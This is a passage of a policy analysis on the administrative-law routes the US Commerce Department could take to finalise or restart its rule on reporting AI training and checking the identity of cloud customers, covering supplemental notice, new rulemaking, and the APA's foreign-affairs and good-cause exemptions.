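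Issuing a supplemental notice is probably the best route if Commerce wants the rule to survive a lawsuit. It would be slower, because the White House would normally review the supplemental notice as well as the final rule. Even a quick supplemental rulemaking would probably take more than a year, assuming a five-month review like that of the original proposal, two months for comments and several months to answer them.

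Commerce could fix a lack of notice by issuing a supplemental notice that proposes a narrower requirement to report AI training, perhaps tied to malicious cyber use, with a precise threshold. It could not use a supplemental notice to restore the reporting requirement it proposed in 2024, because Executive Order 14110, which delegated the authority for that requirement, has been revoked.

### Starting again

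Commerce would need a new order from the President or a new law to require the full training report. It would then publish a new proposal, probably under a new RIN, and repeat the whole process. It could reuse the parts of the 2024 draft that drew little criticism, but would have to take comments on them. Starting again would also make sense if Commerce wanted a fundamentally different rule, such as one that applied only to large amounts of computing power. The first attempt took three years to reach a proposal, but Commerce would now have a draft to work from.

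Commerce may be able to skip public comment, because the APA's comment requirements do not apply to the extent that a rule involves a "foreign affairs function" of the United States. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that this function includes all federal efforts to control the transfer of goods, services, data and technology across U.S. borders. Such transfers would seem to include renting an American server to someone in Brazil.

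Courts have usually read the exemption more narrowly. In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York required the government to show that public rulemaking would have definitely undesirable international consequences. Commerce would struggle to show this for identity checks because it has already taken comments on them from foreign industry groups without any obvious diplomatic harm. It might have a better case for a special measure against a particular country. Trump also told the Secretary in Executive Order 13984 to propose the rules for notice and comment, so using the exemption for an entirely new identity rule would contradict that instruction unless he changed it.

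The APA also lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", for example when seeking it would be impracticable. Bowers and Sheffner note that agencies sometimes use this exception to issue interim final rules. A major attack from rented American servers might give Commerce a plausible reason to use it. Without such an attack, Commerce would find it hard to claim it had no time for public comment on a rule that Trump first ordered in January 2021.
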